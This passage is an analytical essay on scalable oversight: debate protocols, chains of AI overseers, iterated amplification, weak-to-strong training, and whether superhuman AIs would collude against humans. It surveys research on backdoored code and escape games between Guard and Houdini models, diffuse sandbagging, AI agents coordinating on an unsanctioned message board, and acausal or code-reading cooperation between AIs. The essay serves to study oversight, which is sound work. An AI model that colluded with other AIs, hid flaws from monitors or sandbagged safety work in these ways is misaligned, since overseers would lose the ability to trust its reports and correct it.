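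*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the false claim. Alice, the prover, still divides her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then choose a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. She is rewarded only if she is right about the direction of the error.

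In the example, Bob can say that exactly one of the four ranges contains a factor, and that each range has a 75 per cent chance of containing none. Alice's argument then fails, because it needed all four claims to be true. To rescue it, she would have to show that one of Bob's figures is wrong, but she knows no more than he does about where the factor is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot profitably challenge, without using too much more computation than she does. The extra computation depends heavily on the number of smaller claims at each step, growing by a factor of 64 for two claims, about 4,000 for four and about a billion for ten. Arguments must therefore branch into only a few parts at a time.

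To win, an honest Alice must also know the answer to every smaller claim in her argument, and the argument must be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts create only limited doubt about the whole. If each part is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*, for some fairly small number *ρ*. Suppose two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse that conclusion, so *ρ* is 4. A chain of 100 steps that all have to hold has a *ρ* of 100.

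If an honest Alice has only a delicate argument, the method rejects it even though it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it errs on the side of safety, but it could leave an honest Alice with very little reward. She is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With five levels, this is 1/4,096 if *ρ* = 4 and one trillionth if *ρ* = 100. The smaller reward would be hard to distinguish from noise during training.

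The guarantee also assumes that human judgement is right about the claims at the very bottom, and that training leads both AIs to play well. The first version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main proof fail. Three of the co-authors found the error and corrected it in a version dated July 2026.

### What debate experiments have found

The newest large experiment tested whether debate can correct people who start out wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three rounds of at most 100 words each. Non-expert human judges chose a statement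 before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

Five experiments produced 507 human decisions. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In consultancy, where a single AI argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. The best method, in which several people judged the same debate and some votes counted more than others, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

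Debate therefore helped, but individual judges were still wrong in 42 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also conclude that the benefit carries over to related questions. Their evidence for this is weak, because although accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, their own statistical test does not rule out chance.

AI judges gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9, although that drop was not quite statistically significant. Groups of AI judges did no better, whatever their size. When groups of similar AIs discussed a case, minorities abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. These results are a bad sign for plans to save time by replacing the human judge with a weaker AI.

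In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions under which debate does help a weaker AI judge. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers could score these judgments exactly because they had tests for the programs and answers to the puzzles.

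In three of the five pairs of models tested, adding the critic raised the judge's score by about 14 to 16 points out of 100, compared with judging based on input only from the model that wrote the solution. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. One independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument didn't help.

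The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the judges checked solutions much less often when a critic was present and trusted its opinion instead. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. They also used problems whose answers a computer can test, where people need debate least.

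Neither of these experiments trained the debaters to win, but Carro and colleagues mention two that did. Wells and colleagues (2026) reported that training with a weaker judge made answers to mathematics problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues (2026) reported that training by debate led to less cheating on the training objective than ordinary feedback from an AI. Both results matter more for a powerful guardian than the experiments without training, because a debater that has learned what persuades its judge is a much harder test of the method.

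Researchers disagreed about debate for so long because older experiments gave mixed results. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had two programs argue about a picture of a handwritten digit by revealing a few of its pixels to a simple image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. Between 2022 and 2024, several teams tested debate on questions about a long text. Debate usually helped when only the debaters could read the text, since they could quote from it. When the judges had the same information as the debaters, it often did no better than letting the judges answer alone. Much of the early success may therefore have come from passing on facts rather than exposing bad reasoning.

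### Wentworth on verification

All these methods rely on checking an answer being easier than producing one. Wentworth disputes this as a general rule in his essay *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He argues that people get the idea from problems in NP, a class that by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

His counterexample is that writing a computer program that eventually stops is easier than checking whether any given program will. Anyone can write one that prints a word and ends, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops.

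Several readers replied that Wentworth had made the task harder than it needs to be. Someone who asks for a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. One reader explained that in complexity theory, verifying an answer means checking a proof that comes with it. The person asking for the program can also require the supplier to include a short proof that it stops.

Another reader compared this approach to how websites handle visitors' posts. It is hard to tell whether an arbitrary piece of web code is harmless, so most websites don't let visitors post any. They offer a few simple formatting marks instead, which can do no damage. People can likewise require an AI to deliver its work in a form that is easy to check. They will have to reject good work that doesn't fit the form, but they won't need to check everything an AI could write.

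Wentworth thought an adversary makes checking harder, because an AI that wants to deceive people will look for work that seems obviously fine and isn't. He added that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. He expected almost nobody would feel competent to review if they faced a death sentence for missing an error. The reader who had first objected answered that nobody would be competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegation needs only a "meaningful probability" of catching a fraud.

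Whether that is enough depends on what happens after a fraud succeeds. A reviewer who catches one fraud in five has an 89 per cent chance of catching at least one in ten attempts, which could deter embezzlement. But if the first successful fraud would be a catastrophe, the same reviewer would miss it four times in five.

The reader's best argument was that a flaw is easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. Finding a security hole in a large program is very hard, but anyone who finds one can prove it by breaking in. Similarly, alignment researcher Jan Leike says in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that he would find it much easier to judge whether a suspected bug is real than to find it himself. The reader had also looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking code that hides something malicious, and laypeople could understand the tricks quickly once someone had explained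 them. The reader asked for an example of an attack that stays hard to recognise even after it has been explained, and said that finding one would seriously weaken this optimism.

Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence. He pointed to juries, which often reach unreliable verdicts even though a lawyer on each side explains the flaws in the other's case. The reader answered that researchers can look for milder cases, such as flaws that take an expert 10 or 100 hours to confirm, and that in software they can settle any dispute by running the attack.

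That is a good answer for software. The results from Carro and colleagues suggest that Wentworth has a point outside software, since one debater always defended the truth and the judges were still often wrong. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that this disagreement explains most of the difference between his outlook and Christiano's. If people can generally verify solutions, they can safely delegate work to AI, and many of Christiano's other views follow.

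A reader in the thread asked how an AI that is good at pointing out problems helps people when it reports none. Such a report is useful only if the AI could have found any flaws and would have reported them.

### How much trust is left

A bank might ask an AI more capable than any of its programmers to write its payment software. One requirement is that no money leaves an account without the owner's authorisation. The bank can state this precisely, demand a proof that the software complies, and check the proof with several kernels. It must still get the statement right and trust the kernels and the computers. But the displacement argument fails for this requirement, because the bank would be just as safe if the AI were hostile.

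The AI might also have hidden a weakness that the statement doesn't cover, for example by making the program respond slightly faster when part of a secret key is correct. The bank could reward a second AI for every weakness it finds and require a demonstration of each one. This critic needs enough skill and a drive to earn the reward, but it doesn't need good values, so the problem is smaller than full alignment. However, the bank can't prove that the critic has the skill or the drive, and the two AIs might gain more by colluding to keep weaknesses hidden.

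Suppose the bank then asks the AI for a lending policy that will be good for its customers over the next ten years. Nobody can state that goal as a theorem. A critic can raise doubts but can't demonstrate them before the customers have lived with the policy, so the bank's managers will have to go by which AI sounds more convincing. The displacement argument still holds here, unless the managers have some other reason to trust the AIs' judgement, such as a long record of similar decisions that turned out well. People most want a guardian to tell them whether a more capable AI's plan is safe to carry out, and that question is usually more like the lending policy than the rule about payments.

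## Working up from weaker AIs that humans can check

When people can neither prove that a plan is safe nor test it, they might still accept the judgement of an AI they already trust. But the AIs that people can most easily come to trust are those with abilities close to their own, which may not understand the plan. Some researchers hope to solve this in stages. People check a weak AI themselves, use it to help check a slightly stronger one, and repeat this until they have a trustworthy AI capable enough to judge the plan. If this works, people can check the guardian, though only through a series of other AIs.

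### From a policeman to Godzilla

A reader of *Godzilla Strategies* called this the "non-straw" version of the plans Wentworth was attacking. The reader agreed that a plan is doomed if it starts with Godzilla fighting Mega-Godzilla. The non-straw version starts with a Tokyo policeman, a roughly normal human whom people can understand. He helps create a slightly more powerful and better trained policeman, perhaps by working with many copies of himself. If each generation does what the previous one wants, the result is a super-policeman who still does what people want. If a generation finds that its successor would be a Godzilla and doesn't know how to prevent that, it tells people. The reader took no position on whether the first step or the later ones would succeed.

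Wentworth replied by imagining 100 creatures on a smooth spectrum from policeman to Godzilla, each trying to keep the next in check, while the mayor tries to direct Godzilla through the policeman at the other end. He compared this to deciding that the monster fight was "WAY too simple and robust" and adding a hundred levels of recursion to make sure something went wrong. The reader answered that Wentworth should imagine more chains, often interlinked. Some links would break, the reader said, but the plan could survive that, just as Tokyo survives having some corrupt police officers.

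Each of them is right about the chain he or she has in mind. If each of 100 links holds with probability 0.99, a single chain holds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Three separate chains of this kind would have about a 75 per cent chance that at least one holds, but people would still need to know which one. Linking the chains helps much more. Suppose three overseers check each new generation, each misses a problem 5 per cent of the time, and a link breaks only if all three miss it. If their misses are independent, the whole chain holds with probability

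$$(1-0.05^3)^{100}\approx 0.99$$

Each overseer is less reliable than a link in the single chain, yet the interlinked chain almost always holds.

The second figure assumes that the overseers fail independently. If a shared flaw had a 1 per cent chance of making all three fail together at each link, the chain would hold only about 36 per cent of the time. Such flaws are likely because overseers in one generation learn from the same predecessors. The figure also assumes that an overseer near the top, which must judge an AI close to a Godzilla, is as reliable as one near the bottom. Finally, it assumes that developers act on any single objection. The chain involves 300 checks, so even if each overseer raised a false alarm only 1 per cent of the time, developers should expect about three false alarms.

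Wentworth's reply leaves out the warning, which is the plan's best feature. Suppose that, in the single chain, a generation about to build an unsafe successor recognises and reports the danger nine times in ten. The chain then reaches the top safely 37 per cent of the time, stops with a warning 57 per cent of the time, and fails unnoticed 6 per cent of the time, so most of the failures become delays. But this helps only if developers stop when warned, and a company with close rivals may decide that the AI that warned it is being too cautious.

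### Iterated amplification

The idea comes from Christiano's iterated amplification, in which developers repeatedly train a model to imitate a person working with its previous version. The overseer at each step is a person with many copies of the previous model. Together they can be about as capable as the new model, even though neither the person nor the old model is that capable alone. Six of the proposals in Hubinger's survey are based on this scheme.

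Suppose the person always splits a question into five smaller ones and gives each to a copy of the model. After one round of training, the model can do alone what the person did with five helpers. After six rounds, a single answer from the model replaces a tree of work that has 5⁶, or 15,625, simple questions at the bottom. The person never does anything harder than splitting one question and combining five answers.

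In 2018 Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tried the method on small algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, using a simple program in place of the human. The model learned to solve them without anyone giving it the correct answers. Those problems divide neatly into parts, but it isn't clear that judging a ten-year lending policy can be divided the same way.

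A wrong result also becomes more likely as the tree grows. If each simple question has a 0.1 per cent chance of a wrong answer, and one wrong answer spoils the result, a tree of four rounds gives a wrong result 46 per cent of the time, and a tree of six rounds almost always does. The person and the model must therefore catch mistakes as they go, for example by approaching the same question in several ways. That works for accidental mistakes, but a deceptive model could give wrong answers that agree with each other.

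### Measuring a single link

The reliability of a link should depend on how much stronger the new AI is than its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having language models play games against one another. In each game, one player, the Guard, tries to stop the other, the Houdini, from deceiving it or escaping. The models played both roles.

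They rated the models with the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often each player wins. A Guard rated *E*_G beats a Houdini rated *E*_H with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

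The researchers expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, then level off once extra ability no longer helped. They tested this on a simple game where players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because any reply leaves the count within four of 21. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings roughly followed the expected pattern, levelling off once the models had found the winning strategy.

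Engels and colleagues then studied four games that resemble oversight:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret killer. The killer eliminates a player each night, and the surviving players discuss their suspicions and vote someone out each day. The villagers are the Guards.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a third model judges. The debaters are the Houdinis and the judge is the Guard.
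- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a working program. The program must still pass its original tests but give a wrong output on an input the Houdini chooses. The Guard reads the code and decides whether it is suspicious.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to prevent it. Each side submits five actions a month for five months, and another model narrates what happens and decides whether the AI got out.

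They used the ratings to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the final Houdini were 400 points above the first Guard in general ability. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which each newly trusted model becomes the Guard for a stronger one, and chose the number of steps that worked best.

| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap | Side that gains more from general ability | Best number of steps as the gap grows |
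|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Guard | Increases |
| Debate | 51.7% | Guard | Increases |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Houdini | Two over a middle range, one at large gaps |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Guard | Increases |

These odds are poor, and they get worse as the gap grows. Debate has the highest rate only because a judge who guesses is right half the time, so its 51.7 per cent is barely better than no oversight. In Wargames, stronger models made better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. Even so, the estimate of 9.4 per cent implies that the Guards were roughly 400 points behind even when the two sides were equally capable.

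The result for Backdoor Code is less worrying than it looks. Stronger Houdinis won more often because they were better at writing flaws that worked. Working flaws from stronger models were no harder for the Guard to detect than those from weaker models. The flaws were also simple enough that a human would often have noticed them.

### How many steps to take

The model behind these estimates explains why a longer chain can be either safer or more dangerous than a shorter one. Smaller steps make each contest easier for the Guard, but the Guard has to win every contest. In the simplest case, a point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. Let *g* be the total gap in general ability and let *b* be the Guard's advantage over an equally capable Houdini. A chain of *n* equal steps then succeeds with probability

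$$\left(\frac{1}{1+10^{(g/n-b)/400}}\right)^{n}$$

For a gap of 1,000 points, this gives:

| Steps | No advantage for the Guard | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 3% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 13% | 72% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 25% | 86% |
| 20 | Almost 0% | 8% | 77% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 35% |

If the Guard has no advantage against an equal, extra steps only add chances to lose. With an 800-point advantage, six steps are best, and they succeed 86 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for a single step. The reader who proposed the policeman is therefore right that working up gradually can help a great deal. But a hundred levels would be far too many, as Wentworth says, because steps that small are contests between near equals. A Guard with an 800-point advantage wins each one 99 per cent of the time, so its chance of winning all hundred is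 only about a third, as in the first calculation for a single chain.

A developer building a chain like this should first look for a way of checking in which the checker beats an equally capable opponent by a wide margin. Examining short pieces of code might be one. If each new leading AI needs its own chain, the developer has to succeed every time, and Engels and colleagues point out that the chance of keeping control then falls exponentially. With a 10 per cent chance of failure each time, the chance of keeping control drops below half after seven chains.

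The largest assumption is that beating a Houdini turns it into a trustworthy Guard. Catching the killer in Mafia exposes a player that was instructed to deceive, but it doesn't make that player honest, and in a real chain the exposed AI is supposed to oversee the next one. Engels and colleagues measured single contests rather than a chain, so they could not see whether one subtle failure makes the next more likely. The models they used are also far weaker than those of late 2026. Their percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the trade-off between the size and number of steps would apply to any chain in which every step must succeed.

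### Can a weak teacher train a stronger student?

A chain of increasingly powerful AIs needs a way to pass good behaviour from each AI to the next. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, co-led by Jan Leike, that planned to build a roughly human-level AI to do alignment research. Responding to a call for questions for Leike, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how the team would avoid overshooting that level and falling into a "Godzilla trap".

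Later that year, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested a small version of the problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a weak model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then measured how much of the difference between the two models the training recovered:

$$\frac{\text{student's score}-\text{teacher's score}}{\text{strong model's score with correct labels}-\text{teacher's score}}$$

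If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student scores 75 per cent, and the strong model scores 90 per cent when trained on correct labels, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the strong model.

When a model at GPT-2's level taught language tasks to one at GPT-4's level, the student recovered about half the gap, or nearly 80 per cent when training also favoured its own confident answers over the teacher's. This can work because the strong model already has much of the necessary knowledge, and the labels mainly indicate which task to do. But when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap. That task is closer to what developers need because it depends on human judgement.

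The researchers also tried a short chain, in which each model taught a slightly larger one. This helped on chess puzzles but made little difference on the other tasks.

Encouraging a student to overrule its teacher is useful when the teacher makes mistakes and the student is trying to do the same task. It would be dangerous if the student had different aims, because developers would then be training it to ignore corrections. None of the students in these experiments had a reason to resist its teacher, so the results are more about whether ability transfers than whether good aims do.

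### How much research must AI do?

Weak AIs could also do alignment research, so that people understand a stronger AI before they build it. One reader of *Godzilla Strategies* thought that researchers could also run experiments on an aligned AI of about human level, which would be much closer to the systems they worry about, and use it as the starting point for iterated amplification. The reader considered both uses fragile, since one misaligned AI at the start could ruin everything, but expected a human-level AI to be much easier to align than an arbitrarily capable one.

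Whether this would be enough depends on how far short of a solution humanity would otherwise fall. That was the crux of the August 2022 conversation between Eli Lifland and Wentworth. If AI did half the research, it would double the total, but Wentworth thought this would almost never matter because he expected people either to succeed anyway or to miss by more than a factor of ten.

Suppose, for illustration, that the problem needs between 1 and 1,000 times as much research as people will do, and that each tenfold range is equally likely. Doubling the research would then be enough in 10 per cent of cases, and multiplying it by ten would be enough in 33 per cent. Wentworth expects very few cases at the low end, which makes both figures smaller. Nobody has a good way to measure the shortfall, since a problem that looks nearly solved may have an undiscovered part that is harder than the rest.

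Lifland largely accepted Wentworth's point about the factor of ten but remained relatively optimistic, partly because he had less hope than Wentworth for approaches that don't rely on AI. If those alternatives are worse, that is a good reason to try AI assistance, though it doesn't make AI assistance more likely to work. He also noted that researchers already depended on AI in small ways, since Google's search engine used a language model.

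Their arithmetic leaves out the time people spend checking. If AI does a share *s* of the work, and checking a piece of its work takes a fraction *v* of the time a person would need to do it, output grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+sv}$$

If AI does nine-tenths of the research and checking takes a tenth as long as doing, output grows by a factor of 5.3, rather than the factor of ten possible without checking. If checking takes a quarter as long, the factor is about three. Even if AI does everything, the factor can't exceed 1/*v*, where *v* is the time checking takes divided by the time doing takes. To exceed that limit, people must check faster or leave some work unchecked. But Wentworth exempted research assistants from his criticism because a human stays in the loop.

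Checking may be slower for alignment research than for other AI research. Test scores can show whether a new training method makes a model better at programming, but there is no comparable test for whether a method stops a model from hiding its aims. A misaligned research assistant could also do slightly worse work on many safety projects without any single result looking suspicious. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, treats this as a separate threat called "diffuse sandbagging". It argues that developers would probably limit the harm from the forms of misalignment it considers most relevant.

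### How much research AI was doing by late 2026

By 2026 AI could make a substantial contribution to research, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how large that contribution was inside a leading company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI.

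These figures allow a rough comparison with Lifland's half. If progress is now twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then AI supplies about 40 per cent of current progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range for the overall speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3. With the same 80 per cent, AI's share would be between 18 and 53 per cent. Even the top of this range is well short of nine-tenths, though the true share could be higher because the calculation leaves out any help AI gave in the earlier period.

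The estimate is also uncertain in ways that these figures don't capture. As Lorica notes, the speed-up falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help competitors, so outsiders can't check how well the data support the central figure.

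Even if the figure is right, it measures progress in making models more capable, and a chain needs alignment research to keep pace. If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, each new generation will arrive after about as much alignment work as before, done in fewer months. Human checking doesn't speed up in the same way, so if generations arrive twice as often, people have half as long to examine each one. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts AI that fully automates its own improvement less than a year away. That would require the acceleration to continue, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it.

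### Safe because they are weak

The policeman plan depends on people having good evidence that each AI is safe before they use it to build or check the next. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the evidence for Anthropic's models as of July 2026. The three METR researchers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

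The reviewers described the report's evidence as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

This judgement is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but it is a problem for the chain. An AI that is too weak to cause a catastrophe may be a reasonable first monitor. But its weakness gives people no reason to trust its reports about a stronger successor, and weakness won't make the successor safe. To extend the chain, developers need the evidence about the AI's aims that Jurkovic and colleagues found lacking.

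Upper limits on a model's capabilities are also hard to establish. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5, then a new Anthropic model, 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tested, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on a separate research task, focused on the wrong measures of success. METR concluded that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this conclusion partly on trends and information from Anthropic, because the tests were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. By November, the capabilities that matter for AI research were becoming harder to measure, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Without such measurements, a developer can't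 tell how much more capable a new model is than the previous one in the chain.

Deciding when to stop has proved difficult too. Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning that AI is accelerating AI research. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February case that the risk from automated research was low and found the conclusion inadequately supported, partly because a survey of how staff used the models was too small and imprecise to be much evidence about the risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic's own assessment failed to detect that the company had passed a point at which it had meant to take more care.

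Anthropic's August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, which is close to the policeman's job of telling people whether the next generation is safe. Claude belongs to the family of models under review, so it could share any flaw that the assessment overlooked. For now, people such as METR's staff can read the same arguments and reach their own conclusions, but the plan most needs the AI's verdict when people can no longer do that.

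## Would superhuman AIs collude against the humans who rely on them?

A guardian capable enough to check a superhuman AI may also be capable enough to make a deal with it. Panels of guardians, debates and chains of overseers all rely on AIs continuing to oppose one another even when they might gain more by cooperating. If they cooperate, the guardian sees the danger and deliberately doesn't report it, rather than missing it by accident.

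Researchers disagree about what *collusion* covers. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a 2026 LessWrong post, takes the view in its title and points out that if a monitor reported an AI's plot, that AI could accuse the monitor of colluding with the humans. A reader replied that collusion is a secret agreement. Secrecy is a useful warning sign while people can still switch AIs off, because AIs with unwelcome plans then have a reason to hide them. But the OpenAI agents that coordinated on an unsanctioned message board in 2026 rarely tried to avoid human notice, and most people who discussed the case still called it collusion. The arguments about superhuman AIs concern collusion in the broader sense of cooperation between AIs against the wishes of the people who set them to check each other.

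### Twenty superintelligences and humanity

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, published in the same month as Wentworth's essay, lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. One is that superhuman AIs would collude against humans. He imagines twenty superintelligences that all want different things, living alongside humanity. He thinks the natural outcome is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity", so people could not rely on them to keep one another in check.

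He also gives an example with only two AIs. One designs microscopic machines, and the other checks the designs. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer may not be able to work out what the checker wants, but it can still commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it gains far more by approving a dangerous design than by reporting it. The people in charge see only that one AI proposed a design and the other found nothing wrong with it.

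The argument has four premises:

1. The AIs have long-term aims of their own, and none of them cares about people.
2. Each would get more of what it wants from a share in a joint takeover than from doing its job.
3. The AIs can make a deal that each can rely on the others to keep.
4. People cannot join the deal, because they cannot tell what a superhuman AI will really do.

If all four hold, the AIs will make the deal with one another and leave people out.

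Two AIs can both gain by colluding against humans even if their plans for the universe conflict. When Yudkowsky and Drexler argued about collusion on LessWrong in 2022, a reader attacked premise 2 by arguing that AIs with different plans cannot all carry them out, so they are in a zero-sum game, in which one side can gain only what the other loses. But suppose each of two AIs values controlling the universe at 1, and values both the other's victory and its own shutdown at 0. If they overthrow humanity and toss a coin for the universe, each expects 0.5. If they betray each other and people shut both down, each gets 0. The coin toss would have an expected value of 0 only if each AI valued the other's victory at -1.

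Yudkowsky accepted that if people could make two AIs with exactly opposite aims, at least one might have a reason to betray the other. He thought this would take far more control over an AI's aims than anyone has. The reader answered that inverting an objective is easy. That is true of the objective used in training, since debate already gives the two AIs opposite rewards. But an AI can do well on an objective in training without adopting it as an aim, and two AIs that learned to win debates might share an aim that neither can achieve by debating.

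The same reader made a better point about premise 1, which was that it would be surprising if none of twenty AIs turned out even partly aligned. If AIs can read one another's aims, the partly aligned ones could then find each other and might form a coalition. The ability to coordinate therefore doesn't necessarily favour the misaligned AIs, though the coalition would protect people only if its members cared enough about them and were strong enough to win.

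Premise 4 explains why a selfish AI would not partner with people. Another LessWrong writer imagined AIs that promise never to use a deadly new technology against anyone who can check the promise by inspecting their code and verifiably make the same promise in return. Other AIs could meet that condition, but humans could not. Yudkowsky added a form of the displacement argument, that if people could read a superhuman AI well enough to bargain with it, they wouldn't need several to balance one another. They could bargain with one, or build one that they knew would cooperate.

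### How rivals could trust each other

The third premise is the hardest to establish. Two AIs that distrust each other are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets 0.

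Two AIs might cooperate in the dilemma because they reason alike. If an AI plays against an exact copy of itself in the same situation, the copy will make the same choice, so the only possible results are 3 points each or 1 each. An AI that takes this into account will cooperate without communicating. This is the acausal agreement that Wentworth listed among the known ways Godzilla plans can fail.

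The players need not be perfect copies. If the other AI makes the same choice with probability *s*, cooperating is worth 3*s* on average, and betrayal is worth *s* + 5(1 − *s*). Cooperation is better when

$$3s>5-4s,\qquad\text{that is, when } s>\tfrac{5}{7}\approx 0.71$$

Thane Ruthenis, a LessWrong writer who defends Yudkowsky's conclusion, expects superhuman AIs to pass a threshold like this even if different companies build them. He argues that poor reasoners are each biased in their own way, but only one action best serves a given aim in a given situation, so reasoners will think more alike as they improve. He compares them to two criminals who know each other so well that they give the police the same alibi without agreeing on it beforehand.

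The calculation works only for an AI that treats its own choice as evidence about the other AI's choice. An AI that considers only what its action will *cause* treats the other's choice as already fixed, and betrays the other AI even if *s* is 1. Christiano thinks designers can influence which way an AI reasons, but one of Drexler's readers doubted that anyone knows how to build an AI that treats its own copy as a stranger. Ruthenis's claim that good reasoners converge is also weaker than it sounds. Two excellent chess players will often pick the same move in the same position, but that doesn't help them coordinate if neither can see the other's board. Similarly, two AIs with different information might reason equally well and still not know whether the other can cooperate.

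*Reading each other's code* would give AIs firmer grounds for trust. Economists and computer scientists study this with games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. The simplest example is IsMeBot, which *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) uses to introduce the idea. IsMeBot cooperates with exact copies of itself and betrays every other program. Two IsMeBots therefore cooperate even if they meet only once, and neither player can do better by switching programs. But adding a single comment to one of the programs would make them betray each other.

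A more robust program looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs will cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By the theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "both programs cooperate". If it had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The theorem therefore implies that such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate.

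These results are about tiny programs written for the purpose. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) reports that some designs that look certain to betray each other cooperate instead, and that the reverse also happens, even when the designs have full access to each other's procedures. A developer who picked two AIs because they seemed unlikely to cooperate could therefore be wrong.

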